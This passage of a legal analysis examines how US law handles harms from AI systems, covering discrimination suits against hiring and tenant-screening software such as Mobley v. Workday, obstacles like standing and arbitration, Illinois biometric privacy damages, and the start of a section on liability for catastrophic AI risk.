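3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less effect on the group, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The third step could be easier with software than with a human recruiter. A developer can remove one piece of information from the applications, such as each applicant's college, run them again and compare the results.

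The 56-year-old applicant would have a harder time than someone suing over race or sex under Title VII. In an age case, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff can't win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the employer's needs. Title VII plaintiffs who prove only disparate impact can recover lost pay and get a court order against the practice, but they can't get damages for distress or punitive damages.

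### How large a gap counts

Suppose a screening tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance at least 160 women to reach a ratio of 0.8.

The other common measure is how likely the gap is to have arisen by chance. Overall, the tool advanced 320 of 2,000 people, or 16%. If it had treated men and women alike, the standard error of the difference between the two rates, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by luck, would be

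√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0164,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The actual gap of 8 points is about 4.9 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly once in a million times. Courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as too large to blame on luck.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the tool had advanced 20 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. If it had advanced 50,000 of 100,000 men and 48,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.96, close to parity, but the gap would be almost nine standard errors. A plaintiff who sues one small employer may therefore have too little data to rule out chance, while one who sues a large software company may have enough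 to show that even a small difference is statistically significant.

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978 as a rule of thumb for enforcement, and it has never been the legal definition of discrimination. It covers race, sex and ethnic group but not age, although an expert can calculate the same ratio for older applicants. The guideline now has less influence on federal enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, explained in 2023 how the guideline applied to AI tools but removed that guidance from its website in January 2025. Even if the agencies dropped the guideline, plaintiffs could still prove disparate impact under the statutes.

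Totals can also hide discrimination. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an overall bias audit while systematically screening out Black applicants. As an illustration, suppose that one employer's tool advances 150 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men, and another's does the reverse. Across both employers, 200 of 1,000 applicants of each sex advance, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1.0, but women applying to the second employer are a third as likely to advance as men.

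A large gap still doesn't prove that the tool caused it. The men might have had more relevant experience, so an expert would compare applicants with similar qualifications. That requires detailed applicant data, which plaintiffs often don't have.

### The software company as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on these questions. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to collect and sort applications, and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He says another job matched the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard.

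In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, which let him challenge all the rejections in one case. But the federal statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it only supplies software. Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support any of his theories of why Workday was liable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She let him file a new complaint and allowed part of it to proceed in July 2024.

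All three statutes define an employer to include its agents. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional part of their role to it, such as rejecting applicants. She drew on an earlier case in which an outside firm administered retirement benefits using life-expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men. That firm was liable as the employer's agent. Lin thought it would make no sense for the firm to escape liability if it had instead sold the employer a program that did the same calculations.

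Not every software company is an agent of the employers that use its product. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards those over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software has taken no part in the decision. By contrast, Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but doesn't tell them it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

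Workday argued that the Ninth Circuit had ruled out this kind of liability in 1993, when it held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin replied that Workday is not an individual employee with limited resources, and that its customers allegedly don't tightly control its tools. Her reading is persuasive, but the Ninth Circuit has not yet reviewed it in this case.

Lin rejected two of Mobley's other theories and let only the disparate-impact claims go forward. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday did not look for candidates on employers' behalf. She also ruled that he had not shown that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

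Under her test, the more of the decision the software makes, the more likely its maker is to count as an agent. A vendor could therefore reduce its risk of liability by designing the product to leave the last step to a human recruiter, even if most recruiters simply accept the software's ranking.

In the July 2024 ruling, Lin accepted Mobley's long run of rejections as a plausible sign of disparate impact. His experience was a good reason to examine the software, but it is weak evidence of how the software affects Black, older or disabled applicants in general. The plaintiffs have since said that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would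 get none. That makes Mobley's record unusual, but his chances were not independent, since he presumably gave every employer much the same work history. Among so many applicants, thousands could have similar records without any discrimination.

### The age collective

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which others with similar claims can choose to join. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. In addition, either the employer must have received that result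 or Workday's system must have rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that the group had no members because the company doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a low score could count as a denied recommendation, but left the two sides to work out where to draw the line.

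Workday also argued that employers can turn its AI features off, and that the features might affect applicants differently across employers. Lin answered that the definition already excludes anyone whose application the AI did not assess. In her view, differences between employers do not prevent plaintiffs from using statistics to show the overall effect of a common system.

Lin also rejected Workday's objection to the size of the group. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is not a reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025, she expanded the group to include applicants whom employers had assessed with tools from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the previous year.

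The ruling also made it easier to show an injury. Someone who wants a court to stop the practice need only show that it denied her an equal chance to compete and that she intends to apply through Workday again. She doesn't have to prove that she would have got the job. But to receive money, she may have to show that she was qualified. So even if the 56-year-old applicant could help to change the software, she might not recover any lost salary.

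The court did not find that Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs only had to meet a low standard, similar to the one for surviving a motion to dismiss, and the immediate result was permission to notify other applicants. Workday could ask the court to break up the group later, after both sides had gathered evidence.

### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs have had difficulty gathering that evidence. They wanted the results of bias tests that Workday had run on its tools. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data from these tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did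 not waive the privilege.

The plaintiffs also asked for data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. A year earlier, Lin had thought that Workday could probably get this data, because its contracts allow access under a court order. Beeler found that this did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday has no right to demand the data whenever it likes. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

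She did order Workday to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools when it hires, so the reports might show whether it knew of possible disparities.

The ruling on privilege affects whether liability discourages companies from looking for problems, because a company that can keep its bias tests confidential has less reason to avoid running them. But a rejected applicant then can't see the tests, even if they measured the disparity she has to prove. Workday has said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. That may be true, but the plaintiffs can't verify it from the tests.

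### The 2026 rulings on age, disability and state law

On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. The relevant provision refers to a person's "status as an employee", and the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that it doesn't protect people who are only applying. Workday also argued that Congress had considered bills to cover applicants and never passed one. As HR Dive (2026) reports, Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed bills. She also found the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants persuasive, although courts no longer have to defer to agencies on such questions after a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

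Bussing is right that Lin's ruling was not new for her own court, which had reached the same conclusion in 2017, but two appeals courts disagree. The point is therefore less settled than Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, where she argues that the ruling changed very little because applicants have brought these claims for years. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, and Lin refused because an appeal would not end the case any sooner. The 56-year-old applicant could therefore spend years pursuing a federal claim before the Ninth Circuit rules that the law does not allow it.

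The plaintiffs may also be able to hold Workday liable under California law. In March, Lin dismissed their claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act because they had not linked their rejections to California. The plaintiffs then rewrote the complaint to say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin let these claims proceed on June 22, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under California law, a company that does an employer's hiring work is directly liable for its own part in any discrimination, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that Workday's customers are liable too. Applicants in other states can also rely on this law if the wrongful conduct took place in California. The state claims include age discrimination, so they might survive even if an appeals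 court threw out the federal age claim.

The June ruling also revived a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma. In March, Lin had found that the complaint alleged no facts explaining how software could discriminate against someone with her conditions, and Bussing doubted that a screening tool would reveal them. The new complaint alleged that the tools can detect medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example of these "proxy indicators".

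One of Workday's main public defences is that its tools are not trained to use, or even identify, traits such as race, age or disability. This is a good reply to a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because a graduation year can act as a proxy for age, and a college as a proxy for race, without anyone labelling them that way.

### The filings before the March 2027 hearing

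On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). A class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out, so it is a much larger threat to Workday than a collective that people have to join. On November 10, Workday opposed the classes and, in a separate filing, asked Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by then. Lin will hear the two motions on March 9, 2027.

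| Question | The plaintiffs' position | Workday's position | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rejects applicants? | Workday's tools take part, and some rejections come within hours | Recruiters and managers at each employer do | The allegations are enough to treat Workday as an agent |
| Is there a common practice? | Yes, Workday's AI recommendation system | No, two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses and configures them | There is enough in common to notify older applicants |
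| Did the AI assess those who joined? | Yes, they were denied recommendations | There is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority | Nothing yet |
| Did the tools disadvantage older people? | Yes | The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age or give an opinion on causation | Nothing yet |

If Workday is right about the expert, the age case has a serious gap, because the plaintiffs have to prove a disparity and may not have measured one yet. Workday says the data they obtained doesn't include age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could substitute for age when notifying applicants. An expert might estimate ages the same way, but only for people whose records include a graduation date.

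Workday makes a weaker argument from the plaintiffs' own accounts. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from almost 500 that had not. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this similarity is weak evidence about the software. A comparison of the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers would be good evidence.

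Much may depend on which part of *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) better fits the facts. The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class over pay and promotions, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. But the Court also accepted that applicants could sue together if an employer had used one biased test on all of them. Workday describes hundreds of employers each making their own choices, much as Wal-Mart's managers did, while the plaintiffs describe something like a single test. Using the same algorithm to score applicants for every employer resembles such a test, but less so if each employer changes the settings and decides what to do with the scores.

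If Workday wins in March, applicants would have to sue separately, and few could afford the statistical evidence such a case needs. The win would not establish that Workday's tools are fair.

### SafeRent and tenant scores

Housing cases raise a similar problem, and one has already ended with payments and changes to a tenant-screening product. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher, a government subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. She had a long record of paying on time, but SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score, and the building's managers turned her down.

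She and other plaintiffs sued in 2022. They argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the value of the voucher. SafeRent said it only supplied a score and landlords made the decisions. In July 2023, a federal judge let the main housing claims go ahead. The Fair Housing Act forbids discriminatory practices without limiting liability to landlords, so the plaintiffs had less need than Mobley to show that the company they sued was somebody's agent.

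SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, and admitted no wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless outside experts validated the scoring. This restriction may matter more than the money because it protects future applicants who never sue.

The settlement suggests that a vendor can face pressure over a score even when someone else makes the final decision, but it set no precedent on whether the score was unlawful. The case was also simpler than Mobley's in one important way, because Louis knew that a score had counted against her, while Mobley has had to infer from the timing of his rejections that software was involved.

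A newer California lawsuit concerns that kind of secrecy. According to HR Dive, it accuses Eightfold AI of building reports on job applicants without their knowledge or consent, partly from unverified outside sources, and using those reports to rank the applicants by their "likelihood of success".

### The federal retreat

The Justice Department backed the SafeRent plaintiffs' reading of the law in 2023, and the EEOC supported Mobley, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In April 2025, however, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritizing enforcement of disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal funding.

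An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the legal landscape as fractured and reports that AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, supports Mobley's theory.

But the EEOC's retreat makes the cases harder to win. The agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually can't get them until she has persuaded a judge that her claim is plausible. Courts also give some weight to the agency's views. In March 2026, Lin relied partly on the EEOC's reading of the age statute, and a later court may find that reading less persuasive if the agency abandons it.

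### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024, Colorado tried to go further than federal law by passing SB 24-205, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This requirement was close to the negligence duty that judges have not created, but only the state's attorney general could have enforced the statute, so rejected applicants could not have sued under it.

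The duty never took effect. The law was due to start on June 30, 2026, but on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which repeals and rewrites the part of the state code that contained the earlier law (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

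The old law required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination, whereas the new one relies mainly on notice and disclosure. Neither gives individuals a new right to sue. According to a BillTrack50 summary from shortly before the bill passed, a company would have 60 days to fix a problem before the state acted. A company that discriminates can still be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, but failing to look for bias is no longer a violation in itself.

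For those existing claims, the new law divides fault between developers and deployers. For example, a court might award a rejected applicant $80,000 and find the employer 25% at fault for using the tool without ever checking its results, and the developer 75% at fault for training it on biased data. The employer's share would be $20,000 and the developer's $60,000. The law also restricts contracts that would undo this division. Otherwise, a developer with more bargaining power could make the employer agree to cover any discrimination claim, including the developer's $60,000. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the law voids clauses that protect a party from paying for its own discriminatory acts, and advise companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

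It isn't clear how Colorado's rule will work for disparate impact, because a court would have to compare the fault of two companies in a claim that doesn't require fault. The court might look at who chose the training data, who set the cut-off score and who ignored warning signs. Colorado also can't change who is liable under federal statutes, so the rule presumably matters most for claims under the state's own anti-discrimination law. Whether each defendant should owe only its own share is a separate design choice. If so, victims would lose the share owed by any company that can't pay.

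Disclosure could still help the 56-year-old applicant. Workday's main objection to the 15,000 people in the age collective is that most of them can't show its AI assessed them. If each employer had told them at the time that it was using an automated tool, and which one, many of them could answer that objection with a copy of the notice. They would still have to prove that the tool treated older people worse.

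## Why many harms never become successful claims

An applicant who never learns that software scored her application cannot sue over it, however good the discrimination statutes are. People who do find out may still fail to get into court, or be unable to afford to prove their case. Yu and Hutson, working with two colleagues at the University of Washington, compared federal court opinions about AI with public reports of AI harm. Their comparison gives some evidence of how many harms never become successful claims.

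### What federal judges write about

On April 25, 2026, the team searched GovInfo, the US government's archive of federal court opinions, and found 727 opinions with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. One researcher read each of them and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. The researchers developed seven topics by coding small batches by hand, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. They checked 50 of its answers, which closely matched their own.

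| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 that are not about AI in legal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings, such as a filing written with a chatbot | 217 | 38.8% | |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct, mainly torts | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity, mainly discrimination | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
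| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Yu and Hutson compared these topics with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, as it stood on March 16, 2026. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 147 of about 988 incidents, or 14.88%. They put the matching share of court opinions at 4.69%, or 22 out of 469. But their seven topics add up to 559 opinions, apparently because they counted 127 opinions on legal proceedings in one place and 217 in another. Out of 559, the share is 3.94%. The fairest comparison probably leaves out the opinions about AI in legal proceedings, since a lawyer's careless use of a chatbot is a different kind of problem. That raises the share to 6.4%, still less than half the share among incidents.

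Another 84 incidents, or 8.50% of the same 988, involve disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Yu and Hutson find no clear counterpart for these in the opinions. Such harms have led to litigation, as in the case over the fake Biden calls, but the finding fits with how hard it is for voters to find a legal claim.

These figures don't show what proportion of victims win. Discrimination could make up a small share of opinions just because companies sue each other so often over patents and copyright. One lawsuit can also produce several opinions, and many incidents happened outside the United States. The search missed opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", terms common in discrimination cases. It also left out state courts, which heard *Walters* and Starbuck's suit against Google, and any case that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. So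 the study is good evidence that courts see a different mix of problems from the one the public reports, but weak evidence of how large the gap is.

Yu and Hutson suggest that discrimination plaintiffs struggle partly because they often have to prove intent. Constitutional claims do require such proof, but Title VII also allows claims based on disparate impact. Practical obstacles may explain more of the gap between harms and successful claims, and plaintiffs face several of them before a judge considers whether the system was unfair.

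### Finding out

Neuhtah Opiotennione, who was 55, looked for an apartment around Washington, D.C., in 2018 and early 2019. Several property companies were advertising apartments there on Facebook to people aged 50 and under, and she never saw their ads. Facebook lets users click on an ad to ask why they are seeing it, but people who never receive the ad can't do this. She eventually learned about the age limit and sued, but most people in her position would never have known about it.

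Sometimes journalists discover the harm. Clearview AI collected photographs from public websites and used AI to turn them into a search engine for faces. Most people in its database had no reason to know they were in it. According to Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the class actions against the company followed a *New York Times* exposé in January 2020.

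A plaintiff has to describe a plausible violation before she can demand the company's records, so a suspicion isn't enough. A proposed class of Samsung phone and tablet users lost at this stage in a case over biometric data, or body measurements that can identify a person. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data.

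### Standing

In federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing, which means that she has suffered a concrete, personal injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a court can remedy. Opiotennione failed this test, so in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case without deciding whether the companies had discriminated.

In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company*, Opiotennione argued that the companies had denied her an equal chance of seeing the ads. Judge Rushing (2025) answered that the same was true of everyone outside the target group. Opiotennione had not asked the companies for anything and had only scrolled through Facebook waiting for ads to appear. Anyone could find the same apartments on the companies' websites.

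Facebook's technology further weakened her case. The companies had also aimed their ads at people with particular interests, such as pets or luxury goods, and a machine-learning system then chose which members of the target group would see them. Rushing therefore thought it speculative that Opiotennione would have received the ads without the age limit. To answer this, a plaintiff would need to know how Facebook's system chose people, and she could get that kind of information only if the case went ahead.

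The 56-year-old job applicant is in a better position because she applied and was rejected. The ruling is a bigger problem for people whom an algorithm never shows a job or an apartment, since they have usually asked for nothing. They may be able to get around it by running a test. Rushing distinguished a case in which two friends of different races searched Facebook's marketplace at the same time, using the same criteria, and only one saw certain housing ads. The friend who didn't see them had standing because she had made a request and got worse results.

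A legislature can't give people standing to sue in federal court just by declaring a violation illegal. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses had standing to seek damages over the false alerts. State courts can set their own standing rules, so some of these claims can proceed there.

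### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, so a user may have given up the right to go to court before anything went wrong. Yu and Hutson describe these clauses as a recurring way of moving AI disputes out of court. One such clause sent *Battle v. Microsoft* to arbitration.

Arbitration clauses matter most when losses are small, because the terms often forbid customers to bring their claims together, and few people will pursue a small sum alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that California could not stop the company from using an arbitration clause to block a class action. An arbitrator's decision also creates no precedent, so it gives the next customer little help. Arbitration can still be quicker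 and cheaper than a lawsuit, and a user with a large loss may win.

Such a clause may bind the airline traveller, but not the roofing contractor, who can go to court.

### Experts and opaque systems

The contractor then has to pay for his case. In an ordinary American tort suit, each side usually pays its own lawyers and experts, even if it wins. Suppose he lost $12,000 on the cancelled job, and an engineer would charge $40,000 to test the chatbot and explain what the developer should have done differently. He would lose money even if he recovered the full $12,000. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $4,000, so the contractor probably couldn't find one willing to advance the expert's fee.

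It is hard for an engineer to trace a harm to its cause because a model's behaviour doesn't come from instructions that someone can read. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. The developer trained a model that tends to make things up, and another company may have chosen to use it for medical questions. The harm was foreseeable, but nobody can trace it to one setting or one decision. At a minimum, an expert has to run many questions through the system and study the answers. A better investigation requires access to the company's files and model.

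Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption. If an AI system causes a foreseeable type of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective unless the company proved that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would move much of the expense to the company, which has the information. The plaintiff would still have to show that the system caused the harm. The contractor could do this fairly easily if he has a copy of the answer and the homeowner's testimony, but it would be much harder for the job applicant, who can't see her score or compare it with anyone else's.

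Even the early stages can take years. Opiotennione waited more than three and a half years for the appeals court to rule that she couldn't sue.

### Suing together

A class action can solve the cost problem, because thousands of people with small losses share one lawyer and one expert. Yu and Hutson found that 37 of the 150 opinions in which individuals were suing involved class actions. Of those 37, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes and only nine on tort claims.

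Before a class action can proceed, a judge has to certify the class. The members' claims must have enough in common for one trial to make sense, and the people who represent them must share their interests. If a chatbot gives 10,000 customers the same wrong refund rule, their claims have a lot in common, but if it gives each customer a different answer, a court may have to ask what each person read and whether she believed it. Workday raises a version of this objection when it argues that every employer uses its software differently.

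The Clearview litigation shows how differences between state laws add to the difficulty. The plaintiffs sued for everyone in the country whose facial data was in the database, and separately for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. Only Illinois had a statute aimed at biometric data. People elsewhere had to rely on general claims, which for the nationwide class meant mainly unjust enrichment. The rules for that claim vary so much between states that Hamilton doubted whether a court could properly certify a nationwide class without a settlement.

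The parties did settle. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the settlement, each resident of the other three named states five, and everyone else one. In July 2026, Hamilton's court threw out the settlement's approval because nobody representing only the nationwide class had agreed to this division. Hamilton accepted that differences in state law might justify it. The same company had copied all these people's faces, but an Illinois resident's claim might reasonably be worth ten times as much as that of someone outside the four states, because Illinois had passed a suitable law.

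### What companies expect to pay

All these obstacles reduce the amount a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, and therefore its reason to prevent that harm. A company that cares only about cost will buy a precaution if

*cost of the precaution < harm avoided × share of the harm it expects to pay for.*

Suppose a retailer's chatbot will mislead 200,000 customers, who will lose $50 each. A $2 million checking system would prevent the whole $10 million loss, so it is worth buying. Suppose also that half the customers notice the mistake, 40% of those can get past the arbitration clause, and a quarter of those recover their money. Then only 5% of the customers are paid (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). The retailer expects to pay $500,000, so it saves $1.5 million by not buying the system. It would buy the system only if it expected to pay for more than 20% of the loss.

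Now suppose a statute entitles each successful customer to $1,000 instead of $50. If 5% still recover, the retailer expects to pay 10,000 people $1,000 each, or $10 million. That equals the full harm, so the checking system becomes a good investment. The award has to be twenty times each customer's loss because only one customer in twenty recovers.

But the larger sum can also increase the number of people who recover, because few lawyers want a $50 case and many would want a class action worth $1,000 a person. The retailer would owe $100 million for a $10 million harm if half the customers recovered, and $200 million if all of them did. It might then withdraw a chatbot that was useful on the whole. A legislature that sets a fixed sum is in effect guessing how many victims will recover, and the guess may be badly wrong if courts or lawyers make claims easier.

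The formula also leaves out legal costs, lost customers and fines, which give companies further reasons to be careful. But a victim's chance of recovering damages still matters, especially for outsiders like the contractor.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois has tried fixed damages on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 generally requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the eye, hand or face. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a winning plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or her actual loss if that is greater. The company may also have to pay her legal and expert witness fees.

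Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act removes several of these obstacles. A worker who presses her finger to a time clock knows that it has scanned her. She has to show that her employer took the scan without proper consent, but not how the software works or what losses the scan caused her. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue even if the violation did them no further harm. Class actions are also easier, because an employer usually treats all its workers the same way. According to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*, a federal judge certified classes of workers even though some might have signed consent forms.

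In the study of federal opinions, data protection makes up 7.69% of the 559 opinions, and privacy and security make up the same share of the incidents. The exact match is a coincidence, and Yu and Hutson warn that the two categories cover different things. Still, data protection shows no shortfall like the one for discrimination, and they name the Illinois law as a recurring basis for data protection suits.

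Awards can become excessive when damages are counted per violation. In a 2023 case against White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each fingerprint scan was a separate violation. Someone who clocks in and out with a fingerprint can easily make 500 scans a year. Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* describes a plaintiff with 1,500 scans, who could have asked for up to $7.5 million. No plausible estimate of how many victims go uncompensated would justify that amount for one worker's fingerprint.

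The court recognized the danger of what it called "annihilative liability" but left it to the legislature. It also noted that judges don't have to award the full amount. Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023) explains that a judge can choose a sum that compensates people and deters violations "without destroying a defendant's business". This discretion protects companies from the worst outcome, but it makes the award hard to predict, and a defendant that could lose millions per worker may settle a weak case.

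In August 2024, Illinois amended its biometric privacy law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that this limit also applies to cases that were pending when it took effect. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the change affects only what a plaintiff can recover, not what a company may do. Under the limit, the worker with 1,500 scans would get at most $5,000 for their collection.

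Illinois state courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, and several had refused to apply the BIPA amendment's limit on damages to older cases. Some plaintiffs may even end up in state court because of the limit. Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* notes that the limit reduced one plaintiff's damages below $75,000, the minimum for many individual suits in federal court.

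Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink. But the law still gives companies a reason to be careful. In October 2026, a transport company was offering workers about $964 each in a $925,000 settlement over a biometric time clock (Aljets, 2026, *ITS Technologies & Logistics settles biometric privacy class action for $925,000*). The same month, a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial over face scans in its Photos app (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).

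The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), which campaigns for businesses, complains that Illinois courts have encouraged "no-injury lawsuits". Its objection to awarding damages for each scan is reasonable. But requiring proof of financial loss would defeat nearly every claim under the state's biometric privacy law, because a copied fingerprint rarely costs its owner anything until someone misuses it. Limiting each person to one payment seems better, since it keeps workers' claims worth bringing and lets employers estimate their liability by counting their workers.

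Fixed sums still help plaintiffs only if the defendant can pay. If Clearview had owed $1,000 to each of just one million Illinois residents, it would have owed $1 billion. Settlement talks failed in 2022 because the company was short of money, and the retired judge who mediated the case thought a trial might use up its assets before the plaintiffs received anything. The settlement that Hamilton's court later rejected would have given the plaintiffs the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, so they would have gained most if its face-search business grew.

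The Illinois law also deals with collecting the data, not what an AI system later does with it. Suppose a shop's camera system mistakes a customer for a known thief, and guards throw him out. He may be able to claim $1,000 because the shop scanned his face without consent. If he had signed a consent form, he would have to sue over the false accusation instead, and prove fault and loss.

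## Liability rules designed for catastrophic risk

A retailer whose chatbot misleads customers pays too little when few of them recover their money, but a developer whose model caused a disaster would pay too little even if every victim won in court, because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, is the extreme case of what Weil calls practically noncompensable harm, but much smaller disasters can also exceed what a company can pay. Weil said on AXRP in 2024 that liability policies tended to max out at around $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, roughly the figure US regulators use.

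### What bankruptcy does to deterrence

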